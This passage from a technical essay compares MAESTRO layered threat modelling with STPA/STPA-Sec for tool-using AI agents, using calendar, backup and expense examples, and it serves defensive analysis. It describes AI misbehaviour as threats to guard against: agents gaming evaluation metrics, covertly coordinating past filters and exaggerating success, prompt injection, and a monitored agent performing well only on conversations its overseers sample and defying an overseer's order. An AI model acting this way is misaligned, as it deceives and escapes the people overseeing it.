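Bishop Fox is less consistent and assigns the same flaw, with the same consequence, to two different layers. Under layer 6, it describes a booking agent with too many permissions, which could alter flight preferences or approvals. Later in the same article, in a diagram that combines MAESTRO with STRIDE, the agent can read and write the approval database and might grant an approval that it shouldn't. Here Bishop Fox calls the excessive permissions "a Layer 4 issue".

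This may be a slip, since the heading above the layer 6 example reads "Infrastructure & Deployment", which is close to the name of layer 4. But either layer makes sense, because deciding who may write to a database is a matter of security policy, while the account that carries the permission is part of the infrastructure. Asking about entry, alteration or harm doesn't settle the choice, because an overly broad permission is a weakness before anyone has done anything. If a different team owns each layer, each could reasonably expect the other to withdraw the write access.

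### Failures between agents

The examples so far at least involve a component that an analyst can point to. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, looked for failures that arise when agents work together. Their examples mostly involve a planner, which divides up a task, an executor, which carries out the parts, and a verifier, which checks the results. They judged that OWASP's guide fails to cover ten kinds of failure:

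| Failure | What the guide lacks, in their view |
|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | Breakdowns in step-by-step reasoning between planner and executor |
| Metric overfitting | Agents that pursue a good score instead of solving the task |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | Roles that inherit permissions, such as a verifier that gains an executor's powers |
| Evaluation framework failures | Flawed benchmarks and test logic as weak points |
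| Delegation pressure | A planner that overrides a verifier's objections |
| Affective prompt framing | Persuasion through tone, confidence or emotional appeal |
| Emergent covert coordination | Agents that develop their own signals to get past filters |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | Attacks that split a harmful task among agents, each of which stays within its own rules |
| Context distortion | Security filters that remove or reword part of a message's meaning |
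| Context confusion | An agent that mixes up material from other agents with different roles |

They found that the guide partly covers another seven threats. For example, it covers attackers who manipulate an agent's goal, but not a goal that drifts as each agent in a chain restates it slightly differently. It covers compromised agents that deceive others, but not a legitimate agent that exaggerates its success so that nobody undoes its work. It covers lost trust between agents, but not agents that approve each other's output to keep their scores up. The other four are hallucinations that spread from agent to agent, hidden triggers in a model's weights that let copies of the model coordinate, agents that attack one another because their goals conflict, and AI-written manipulation of the people who maintain open-source software.

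These verdicts are the two researchers' own reading of the guide, with invented examples, and some are open to dispute. They write that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events, but OWASP's T5 covers false outputs that spread through a system. Metric overfitting and evaluation failures clearly belong in layer 5, where Huang already lists manipulated evaluation metrics, so adding a few entries to the list would cover them.

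A planner that overrides a verifier is harder to assign to a layer. Both agents have a model in layer 1 and run on software in layer 3, so a diagram that groups components by function puts them in the same boxes. An analyst could choose layer 7, which covers interactions between agents, but that would record only that some agents interact. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose adding this failure to the list of threats, which would remind analysts to look for it. Analysts would still need to know which agent can overrule which in their own system.

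### Coverage, cross-layer paths and execution context

Supporters of the layered method can reply that it doesn't require a single layer for each threat. Agentic Threat Modeling presents its matrix as a way to ensure coverage. The analyst works along each row to consider a threat in every relevant layer, then down each column to build up a picture of that layer. The form for recording a threat, in Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates*, has room for one or more layers, and the analyst is meant to list all of them if the threat crosses layers. If the marks in the matrix are only prompts to look, an unnecessary one adds a few minutes of work.

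This answer works well for finding threats, though a missing mark may lead an analyst to skip something. It helps less for other purposes, such as assigning work or counting which layer has the most threats. A form that lists layers 1, 3 and 7 doesn't show who should act. Separate fields for the layers where a threat enters, alters something and does harm would fix this with little extra work. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, says the seven layers help teams tell where a threat originates from where it shows up, but they only do so if somebody writes down both.

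The payments study also provides some evidence on coverage. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that applies STRIDE with the help of a language model, once on each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Its 124 scenarios fully matched 19 of the 48 threats the team had found with MAESTRO, partly matched 13 and missed 16. None added a new threat. This favours the layered analysis, but the comparison was between a research team's catalogue and five runs of an automated tool. The team had also worked through attackers, access and goals, so the layers may not explain the difference.

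A second reply points to Agentic Threat Modeling's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* step, which requires analysts to look for cross-layer threats and calls them the most valuable findings. In its main example, the model in an expense agent invents a rule that claims under $1,000 need no receipt, although the real limit is $25. The agent stores the rule, later retrieves it as if it were company policy, and approves a $950 claim without a receipt.

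The playbook then works out what a review of each layer alone would find. A reviewer of layer 1 would record hallucination as a general risk. A reviewer of layer 2 would protect the database against outsiders but overlook the agent's own model as a source of false data. A reviewer of layer 3 would see only tool calls that look correct. Considering the three layers together shows the analyst the threat's route through them, which is much more informative than any single layer number.

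However, the playbook finds this route by "tracing the data flow", and the analyst has to get the data flows from another diagram. The final step of the example, the financial loss, has no layer number. Searching for interactions between layers also gives an analyst no particular reason to examine a planner and a verifier that occupy the same layers.

Leath and Huang offer a third reply in their article of February 2026. It describes how TITO, a tool Leath created to scan an agent's source code for threats, came to include MAESTRO's layers. The aim was to treat the layers "not as labels, but as execution context", so for each finding the tool looks for where the behaviour originates and how it spreads. In one example, TITO scanned an assistant that can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds it identified 24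 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats.

One of the nine was a prompt injection risk in layer 1. TITO traced the model's output to the software that launches the tools, in layer 3, and then to the systems that the tools act on, in layer 4. There were no permission checks along this path. The assistant also saved its conversations, so a single injection could affect later sessions.

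This approach comes closest to meeting the objection, because the layer number now marks the start of a path instead of standing for the whole threat. It still needs a rule for choosing the starting point. The attacker's text arrives through a chat interface, but the path starts at the model, so the scan begins at the layer the attack alters, not the one where it enters. The path depends on the data flows that TITO found in the code. Leath and Huang don't compare the scan with one that follows the same flows without layer numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the layers contribute. The creators of the tool and the framework also produced the results.

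TITO's coverage is also limited mainly to layers 1 to 3, because those are the most visible in source code. Leath and Huang expect that layers 4 to 7 will require information from the running system. Those layers include the monitoring tools, access rules and users, so a source code scan will reveal little about how people learn what the agent has done or whether they can stop it.

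## The control structure of a tool-using agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from relationships that a list of an agent's components doesn't show, such as who can stop the agent and how that person would learn that they need to. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the method in the *STPA Handbook*, mostly with examples from aviation. STPA is based on Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

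### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't start after the crossing. The ferries and the cars' anti-theft device both worked as designed, but the device, fitted by a local rental company, disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car on a ferry does.

Leveson uses cases like this to argue that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. The Mars Polar Lander is a more expensive example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but it was not in the software requirements, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

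Older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that could fail and the chains of events that could follow. Leveson argues that these methods are reliable only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them, and if analysts can study their interactions in pairs. Systems that depend heavily on software often violate these conditions. A layer-by-layer threat review also studies parts separately, so MAESTRO needs its extra step for cross-layer threats.

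STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when control is inadequate to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part is one of several possible reasons for inadequate control. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include design features, procedures, regulation and insurance.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues about the new time reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The leak happens because the model can read private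 event details with one tool and put them into an email with another.

### The four steps

An analyst using STPA works through four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses they won't accept, and the analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to them. For the calendar agent, a loss might be the exposure of private information, and a hazard might be that private event details are available to people the user hasn't authorised. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: private details must stay with authorised people.
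2. Model the control structure. This is a model of the system made up of feedback control loops, each with a controller, a process and the information that passes between them.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The analyst explains why a controller might issue an unsafe control action, and also why the system might carry out a safe command badly or not at all.

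Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, all of which describe the system as a whole. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) listed far more in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which analyses an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. One of the 50 is that the system lacks a central monitoring dashboard. Leveson and Thomas would probably reject it, because it describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. But the long search also showed that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, a hazard the researchers say they wouldn't have anticipated otherwise.

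The later steps can also produce long lists. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions, which could have 80 unsafe control actions (four per control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe control action). Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has taken much less time and money than older methods, and has found everything those methods found and more. However, they developed STPA and are comparing it with other formal hazard analyses. Hong and colleagues call STPA labour-intensive and unsuited to fast software development, which is more relevant to most teams that build agents.

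Doshi and colleagues shorten the method by leaving out the control structure. They go from what stakeholders value to losses, then to the behaviour that could cause those losses. This gives them two requirements for the calendar agent. It must leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorises sharing it, and it must promptly tell all other attendees about every change. This may be enough for a narrow agent with three tools, but a control structure diagram is more useful for an agent with several supervisors.

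### One control loop, part by part

Every control structure consists of loops with the same parts. A controller sends commands to a process and gets information back, and it chooses its next command according to what it currently takes to be true. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, calls these its "beliefs", even when the controller is a simple computer that only stores a value. Here is how the parts apply to the calendar agent:

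| Part | What it does | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Makes decisions and issues control actions | The language model and the program that runs it |
| Control algorithm | Determines which control action to issue | The model's trained weights, together with the operator's instructions |
| Process model | Represents the state of the process, as far as the controller knows it | The events and messages in the model's text, plus background knowledge from training |
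| Actuator | Carries out the control action | The software that changes events and sends emails |
| Controlled process | Changes in response to control actions | The calendar and the notices to attendees |
| Sensor | Detects the state of the process | The tool that lists events |
| Feedback | Brings information about the process to the controller | The list of events |

Errors often arise in the process model. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically after landing. The computer determines whether the aircraft is on the ground partly from how fast the wheels are spinning. On a wet runway, the wheels can slide over the water without spinning fast enough. Even if the speed sensors are accurate, the computer then treats the aircraft as airborne and doesn't brake.

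An agent can make a similar mistake. Suppose the calendar's listing tool returns only the first 50 events, without indicating that there are more. The agent finds nothing at 3 p.m. and moves a meeting there, where it conflicts with an event missing from the list. A more capable model might make the same choice, since nothing in the text it receives shows that the list is incomplete.

Missing feedback can cause trouble even when the controller is a trained professional. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. Leveson recommends adding the missing movement to the simulator rather than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

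### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe and say the list is provably complete. The examples below assume that the calendar agent can also share the user's calendar with outsiders.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not providing the control action causes a hazard | The agent moves a meeting but doesn't email the attendees |
| Providing it causes a hazard | The agent emails colleagues the title of an appointment that is private |
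| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces a new time before saving the change, and the change then fails |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The agent shares the calendar with a client to find a date and leaves it open after they have agreed on one |

The fourth type applies only to actions that have a duration. If the agent opens and closes access with two separate commands, the analyst would record access left open too long as a closing command that comes too late. Hong and colleagues use a checklist of six types because they split the timing errors more finely.

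The second type includes commands that are right in kind but wrong in amount or direction, such as OWASP's example of a booking tool that reserves 500 seats instead of one. An unsafe control action has to specify the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. So the analyst would write that the booking agent reserves 500 seats when the customer has asked for one. The general catalogue entry couldn't supply that context.

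The context must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes about it. "The agent emails an appointment title to colleagues when the title is private" is correct. "The agent emails the title when it wrongly treats it as public" mixes in an explanation, which belongs in step 4. An analyst who settles on one explanation too early may miss others, such as an agent that correctly identifies the title as private and sends it anyway.

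In STPA, an unsafe control action stays on the list even if the system already has a safeguard against it. A company might screen outgoing emails for medical details, but the filter could fail, and nobody would want the agent to write such emails anyway. The analysis therefore does not account for how likely each problem is. MAESTRO's fourth step ranks threats by likelihood and impact, whereas an STPA team can rank its findings by the losses they lead to. Ranking by losses avoids guessing at probabilities, but it gives less help to a team that can fix only a few problems at a time.

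### Drawing the agent

A control structure diagram places components with more authority higher. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. A tool-using agent sits in the middle.

The operator, the company that deploys the agent, sits above it in the control structure. The operator writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and can switch it off, and gets feedback from logs, complaints and perhaps alerts. The user also sits above the agent, makes requests, approves or refuses proposed actions, and learns about the results mainly from the agent's own replies. Because the operator and the user can both command the agent, the analyst should ask what happens when their commands conflict, and whether the operator or the user would find out.

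The permission system is a third controller above the agent. It follows the operator's rules and can allow a tool call, block it or ask the user to confirm it. The things the agent acts on, such as files, email accounts and databases, sit below it. Another agent can also sit below it, receiving tasks and sending back reports. Drawing these relationships as arrows makes it easy to spot a command without feedback, or feedback without a command. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to somebody who can't act on it, and two controllers that can give conflicting commands with no way to resolve them.

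Doshi and colleagues propose a permission system that is independent of the agent and checks each call before execution, so the agent can't bypass it. Its rules block some calls, require others, allow some without asking, and send some to the user for confirmation. In the calendar example, it would block emails containing data that is private to someone other than the recipient, and it would require an email to each attendee after every change. They modelled this in Alloy, a language for checking designs mathematically. Alloy's software quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, though it only searched sequences of limited length.

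The permission system also has a process model, because it has to track which data is private. Doshi and colleagues propose getting this information from labels that tool providers attach to their tools and data, and they acknowledge that an open market would need a way to tell whether the labels are trustworthy. If a provider labels a medical appointment as public, the permission system will let the email through, even though both it and the agent followed their rules.

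The diagram can also extend upwards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Working from public documents, it applies STPA and two related methods, one of which (STECA) checks a system that exists only as a description. The documents named mechanisms that restrict access, commands and execution, but didn't specify who writes the policies that these mechanisms enforce. They also named a controller that could expand a model's deployment, but none that could reduce it. The paper notes that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing them. An outsider can still identify the roles the documents leave out and ask a company who fills them, which is more useful than asking whether its governance is adequate.

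### Controller or controlled process?

Some analysts put the AI at the bottom of the diagram. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) model a simple system in which people are the controllers and the AI is part of the controlled process. Their model covers only the system in operation and leaves out AI controllers, interactions among several agents, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the human controllers.

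The team then goes through the loop and asks how an advanced AI could undermine each part:

- The controllers' decisions may be too slow, or the organisation may depend on the AI so much that nobody is willing to switch it off.
- Their process model may be wrong about what the AI can do or which goals it pursues.
- The AI in the controlled process may ignore commands that conflict with its goals.
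- The channels between them may fail. For example, the AI could manipulate the authentication system so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor.

A long table connects each cause to a characteristic of AI, such as deception or agency. The team intends it as a set of prompts for analysts at step 4.

In an invented test case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags possible bomb plots to a human officer, who is also part of the controlled process. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. Human overseers sample both flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change which terms trigger a flag, or add extra screening.

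The team lists one unsafe control action of each type. The overseers leave an inadequate agent in service unchanged, update an agent that doesn't need updating, act too late, or put an agent back into service because they believe it is safe. The last action includes the overseers' belief in its context, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. It would be better to say that the overseers reinstate the agent while it is still inadequate, and leave their reasons for step 4.

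In one loss scenario, the agent can predict which conversations the overseers will sample and performs well only on those, so the overseers think it is more effective than it is. In another, an overseer orders the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would swamp the officers with false alarms and doesn't comply. When the overseer forces the change through, the hazard gets worse. Leveson and Thomas allow for cases like this, such as a pilot disregarding air traffic control to prevent an accident. The team found its framework straightforward to apply, but it tested its own table on its own hypothetical case and didn't compare the results with those of another method.

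This model places the AI inside the controlled process, so its decision to flag a conversation isn't a control action. The analyst therefore checks the four types of unsafe control action only for the overseers, and a missed bomb plot counts as a malfunction in the process they oversee. If the agent were a controller, the analyst would have to ask separately about missing, wrong and late flags, and about what the agent learns about whether its earlier flags were right.

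Hong and colleagues also place the language model in the controlled process, with data scientists, developers and users as controllers. That works reasonably well for a trail recommender, which only looks up information and gives advice. But an agent that can move money or delete files needs to appear as a controller. It can be both a controller and a controlled process, because each component in the diagram can take commands from those above it and give commands to those below, as an aircraft's automation does. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The controllers in its analysis include the language model, the software that validates the model's output, a gate that controls the export of reports, and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while validation errors are unresolved. This hazard comes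 from the gate, so an analyst who treated the whole tool as one controlled process could easily have missed it.

### Tools, memory and neural networks

Textbook control loops have separate actuators and sensors, but many of an agent's tools are both. A payment tool sends money and returns a confirmation. The simplest solution is to draw the tool twice, once on the control path and once on the feedback path, and to ask what the returned message establishes. "Payment submitted" means that the payment system received the command, but the bank may still reject it. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume their earlier commands succeeded, especially when they have no feedback to the contrary. An agent that reports "paid" after receiving "submitted" makes this mistake despite having feedback.

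Some tools meant for reading data also change it. Opening an email may mark it as read, so the user never notices it. An analyst who draws the email tool only as a sensor won't check it for unsafe control actions. Doshi and colleagues want tools to carry labels such as read-only, write-only and read-write, which would make such cases easier to spot.

A tool's output can influence the agent without having authority over it. A web page might contain instructions that the agent follows, but the page's author doesn't become one of the agent's controllers. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for pilots, who can make air traffic control respond by declaring an emergency but can't give it orders. So the page's text belongs on an upward arrow. Text written by an attacker is one possible cause of an unsafe control action.

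Memory is harder to place in the control structure. Notes that an agent keeps during a single task are part of its process model. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly places memory inside the feedback loop, along with learning and tool use. But if the notes persist between sessions, or if other agents can edit them, it makes more sense to treat the memory as a controlled process. Writing to it is then a control action, and reading from it is feedback. The analyst can apply the four types of unsafe control action to writing, and ask when it would be dangerous to save something, to fail to delete it, or to save it too late.

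In the playbook's example, an expense agent invents a receipt rule, stores it and later retrieves it as company policy. The agent is reading its own earlier output, which may look like independent confirmation, but no information about the real policy has entered the loop. One way to deal with this is to draw a separate feedback path from the company's official policy and require the agent to use it before approving a claim.

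The remaining difficulty is that the agent's control algorithm is a neural network, which nobody can read as a set of rules. STPA already handles human controllers, who can't be read that way either. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces their control algorithm with a "decision-making process", since people don't follow fixed algorithms. The same substitution works for a language model in STPA's first three steps. The analyst can identify an unsafe control action from what the agent does and the actual situation, without knowing how the model reached its decision.

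Step 4 is harder. In a brake computer, engineers can inspect the rule separately from the stored value that shows whether the aircraft has landed. A language model's trained weights contain both the decision-making and much of the background knowledge. If the calendar agent reveals a medical appointment, it may have failed to recognise the title as private, or recognised this and included it anyway. A privacy label would help in the first case, but if the model disregards the label, only a check outside the model would prevent the leak. An analyst who can't tell which happened should plan for both.

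An agent may also change its own control structure. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agency as authority over elements of the control system, including the goals, the choice of tools and the structure of the controller itself. An agent that starts other agents adds components to the control structure while it is running. The analyst can treat starting an agent as a control action and apply the four types of unsafe control action to it, but a diagram from the design stage may be out of date by the time something goes wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, adds that a STAMP model always represents only part of a system. It warns that the more detailed the model is, the more likely people are to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

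### Control levels and architectural layers

Although both look like a stack, a control structure ranks components by authority, whereas a layered architecture groups them by function. A database in layer 2 and a container in layer 4 can be on the same control level because one agent commands both. A planning agent and the verifier it can overrule occupy the same architectural layers, but the planner is one control level above the verifier. This relationship was hard to record in MAESTRO, but a control structure shows it as a single downward arrow.

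Leveson and Thomas say that the control structure also usually leaves out physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread between them. Two agents on the same machine can have no arrows between them and still be exposed to the same flaw in the container software. An analyst who goes through MAESTRO's layer 4 would have a reason to check for such a flaw.

Analysts can also disagree about control levels, as they do about layers. Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will skip it in step 3, but will find the same problem in step 4 when examining what happens if the feedback is missing or late. Carlucci and colleagues, however, expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. The two positions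 are compatible because analysts will still check an arrow they have mislabeled, but not a controller they have left out of the diagram.

A monitoring service shows how far apart the two models can be. In the 2025 version of MAESTRO, it belongs to layer 5 whatever it is allowed to do. In the control structure, its position depends on its authority:

| What the service can do | MAESTRO layer | Place in the control structure |
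|---|---|---|
| Record the agent's actions for the operator | 5 | A sensor on the path from the agent to the operator |
| Record the actions and pause the agent | 5 | A controller above the agent |
| Record the actions, with settings the agent can change | 5 | A sensor for the operator, but also a process that the agent controls |

The service might run the same software in all three cases, and the only difference could be one permission. If it only records, the analyst has to ask whether somebody reads the records and can act on them in time. If it can pause the agent, the analyst has to ask when a pause would come too late or cause damage itself, for instance halfway through a database migration. The baseline that Carlucci and colleagues compiled from public documents includes a 30-minute monitoring delay, so even a service with full authority to pause a coding agent might do so half an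 hour after the agent has changed the code. If the agent can change the service's settings, the operator can't rely on the service's reports about that agent, and the company should remove that permission before addressing the delay.

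## Catalogue threats as causes of unsafe control actions

An analyst using STPA first lists which commands would be dangerous and in what circumstances. Attackers, who have no dedicated place in the control structure, come up only in step 4, when the analyst looks for reasons a controller might issue such a command. An entry in OWASP's catalogue is then one possible reason, alongside faulty sensors, bad instructions and tired staff.

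### Where a threat enters the loop

Leveson and Thomas list what can go wrong at each point in the control loop and ask whether an adversary could be involved. A controller may decide badly because its decision rules are flawed, so the analyst asks whether an adversary could have planted the flaw. The controller's information may be wrong, late or missing, so the analyst asks whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read it. The analyst asks the same about commands sent to the controlled process. In their aircraft example, a brake computer fails to brake because an adversary fakes a low wheel speed, blocks the correct reading, or cuts the power to the sensors.

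For a tool-using agent, these questions give four places where a threat can attach:

| What the threat corrupts | What the analyst asks | Where to look in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A command | Could someone forge, change or block it? | Orders to the agent; the agent's calls to its tools |
| A feedback signal | Could someone forge, change, delay or block it? | Tool results; reports from other agents |
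| A process model | Could someone give the controller a false picture that lasts? | Stored memory; earlier text in the same session |
| A controller | Could someone change how it decides, or wear it down? | The model's weights; the operator's instructions; human reviewers |

An attacker can also act on the controlled process directly, for instance by deleting files with a stolen password. In that case the agent has issued no command, so the analyst has to ask which controller should have prevented the deletion.

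Feedback and process models are easy to confuse, because false feedback causes harm by making the controller's process model wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, separates them by asking whether the controller received correct information about the situation. If it did and still issued the unsafe command, the analyst looks for the cause inside the controller, or for another input that made the command seem reasonable. If it didn't, the analyst traces where the information came from. Two further classes cover sound commands that go wrong on the way to the process, and processes that respond badly to commands that arrive intact.

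By this test, a prompt injection can belong to either category. A hidden sentence that tells an agent to ignore a correct warning leaves the warning in place, so the problem is how the agent weighs its inputs. A hidden sentence that states a false fact gives the agent bad information. More accurate data might help in the second case but not in the first.

Thomas, who is assessing his own method, writes that analysts have tried this approach for eight years, on aircraft, cars and software among other things, and have always found scenarios that people had overlooked. He adds that it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

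### Four threats behind one deletion

Suppose an agent looks after a small company's computers. It can delete old backups, start and stop data copying, close accounts and disconnect infected machines. The head of IT gives it orders, a colleague approves its deletions, and a second agent tests new backups and reports the results. One unsafe control action is deleting a backup when no other intact backup exists. The hazard is that the company's data has no backup, so the next disk failure could destroy it permanently.

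Four of OWASP's threats can cause this deletion:

| Threat | What it corrupts | How it leads to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| T1 memory poisoning | Process model | An outsider plants a note in the agent's memory about a second backup that doesn't exist |
| T9 identity spoofing | Command | An attacker poses as the head of IT and orders the deletion |
| T12 agent communication poisoning | Feedback signal | An attacker changes the second agent's report from "copy failed" to "copy complete" |
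| T10 overwhelming the human in the loop | Controller | An attacker triggers hundreds of harmless approval requests, and the tired colleague approves the deletion too |

Identity spoofing shows why the question about adversaries is necessary. Leveson and Thomas treat a dangerous order from a higher controller as already covered by the analysis of that controller. But when an impostor poses as the head of IT, a review of her commands would find nothing wrong, because she hasn't ordered anything. The impostor's order resembles another case on Leveson and Thomas's list, in which part of the system responds as if a controller had sent a command when it hadn't. To find it, the analyst has to examine the path between the head of IT and the agent.

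T9 could also corrupt feedback, if the attacker posed as the storage service and reported a second backup. So an entry can have several places on a control structure, just as it can have several layers. But each place comes with a particular command and a reason for it, which tells the company what to fix. The company needs to authenticate the person who gives an order and the service that sends a report.

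In T10, the unsafe control action occurs one level up. The reviewer is a controller, and she approves a deletion when no other intact backup exists. The analyst should record this action separately from the threat, because a reviewer could make the same mistake even with few requests to review if the approval screen left out the other backups.

The unsafe action that memory poisoning causes can also happen without an attacker. Thomas lists ways a process model can go wrong: the controller doesn't update it, updates it wrongly or too late, or stops updating it too soon. Poisoning is a wrong update, but a missing update can have the same effect. The note about the second backup might have been true in March, and the company might have closed the second site in June without telling the agent. The agent would then delete the same backup for the same reason. An analyst who started from T1 would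 probably look only for an attacker.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing individual causes, such as a failed sensor, because a list hides how causes combine. Writing "T1" next to an arrow on the diagram would repeat that mistake. A proper loss scenario would explain how the causes combine. For example, an outsider uses a support ticket to plant a note about a second copy of the March backup in the agent's memory. Relying on that note, the agent deletes the March backup, the only intact one, without checking the second site.

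Attaching all four threats to the same command makes a common fix easier to see. The company can have ordinary software refuse any deletion unless that software has itself found another intact backup, which would stop the deletion in all four cases. But the new software is also a controller, and it would fail if it relied on the second agent's reports instead of inspecting the backups.

Some catalogue entries are harder to treat as causes because they describe a cause and its result together. T2, tool misuse, includes both the attacker's deception, which is a cause, and the agent's abuse of its tools, which is an unsafe control action, so the analyst has to separate them. In OWASP's booking scenario, the attacker tampers with the function call, so the agent may have correctly asked for one seat. If so, the analyst should record a safe command that the system executed incorrectly, which STPA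 also covers in step 4.

### STPA-Sec

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), they observe that security and safety specialists have the same basic job of preventing losses, yet have shared little of their recent progress. They intend STPA-Sec to add to existing security methods. A team of security, operations and subject experts identifies the vulnerable states that lead to losses and works out how to keep the system out of them. A threat may be the immediate cause of a loss, but Young and Leveson want the team to concentrate on the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable.

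The procedure hardly changes:

| Step | STPA | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Losses and hazards | Losses and vulnerabilities |
| 2. Model | Control structure | The same |
| 3. Commands | Unsafe control actions | The same, sometimes under the name "insecure control actions" |
| 4. Causes | Loss scenarios | Loss scenarios, including those that an adversary brings about |

In STPA-Sec, a "vulnerability" is a state of the whole system, like a hazard. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) applies the method to a car that its owner unlocks with a smartphone. One of the vulnerabilities it lists is that people without permission can control the doors and the owner doesn't notice. Security engineers usually use the word for a weak spot, such as an encryption key that an attacker can replace, and weak spots of that kind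 appear only in step 4.

Starting from losses is practical because a company can usually say which losses it couldn't accept and controls its own system, whereas it can't list all its attackers or stop them from changing their methods. Yu et al. compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls, whoever the enemy may be. They add that removing one vulnerability can reduce the risk from several threats, as with the backup check. They acknowledge that starting from threats is efficient against known attacks, and think the newer approach is most useful for systems with little history.

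A team that uses STPA-Sec still needs to know how attackers work when it reaches step 4, and OWASP's catalogue is a convenient source for that. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection could look at the arrow from a web page to an agent in the control structure and see nothing wrong with it.

Yu et al. list earlier applications of STPA-Sec, including a gas turbine, an autonomous space system, a small reconnaissance drone and software updates for cars. None is a language-model agent, so most experience with the method comes from systems whose commands engineers defined in advance.

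### Why start with commands?

The case for attaching threats to a control structure rather than to layers rests on four premises.

1. Agents do harm mainly through their commands.
2. Whether a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances.
3. Analysts are more likely to consider the circumstances if their method requires them to write the circumstances down.
4. A control structure gives analysts a list of commands to check.

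The first premise is true of most accidents with tool-using agents. A model that only writes text can mislead people, but it can delete files or move money only when a program carries out its request. The premise fits theft and leaks less well, because a thief may not need the agent to do anything.

The second is hard to dispute, as the booking for 500 seats showed. Deleting a backup is likewise routine if five others exist.

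The third premise is that writing an unsafe control action prompts the analyst to state its context. The context is a required part, so an entry that says only "the agent deletes a backup" is visibly incomplete. A careful analyst using the MAESTRO playbook could describe the dangerous circumstances in the attack scenario, but the record would look complete without them.

The analyst considers all four types of unsafe control action for each command, so the method can find problems that nobody was looking for. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, this procedure found a call to the language model that nobody logs, a set of governing rules that changes between runs, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. Only the tampering clearly requires an attacker. Layers also give the analyst a list to check, but they list components, so a gap shows that a component has been forgotten.

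Together, the premises make a good case that a control structure is better at exposing unsafe control actions. They don't establish that analysts who use one will find more unsafe control actions in practice, since a careless team can fill every cell of a table with trivial entries. The fourth premise is also limited, because the four types are complete only for the commands on the diagram.

### Actions withheld, late or stopped too soon

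The difference between the two approaches is clearest when an agent does too little. The computer-maintenance agent could cause harm in these ways without anyone attacking it:

| Unsafe control action | Type | Closest entry in OWASP's original list |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't close the account of an employee whom the company has dismissed | Withheld | T3 privilege compromise, if somebody later misuses the account |
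| The agent disconnects an infected machine after the infection has spread | Late | T4 resource overload, if an attacker caused the delay |
| The agent stops copying data before the backup is complete | Stopped too soon | None |

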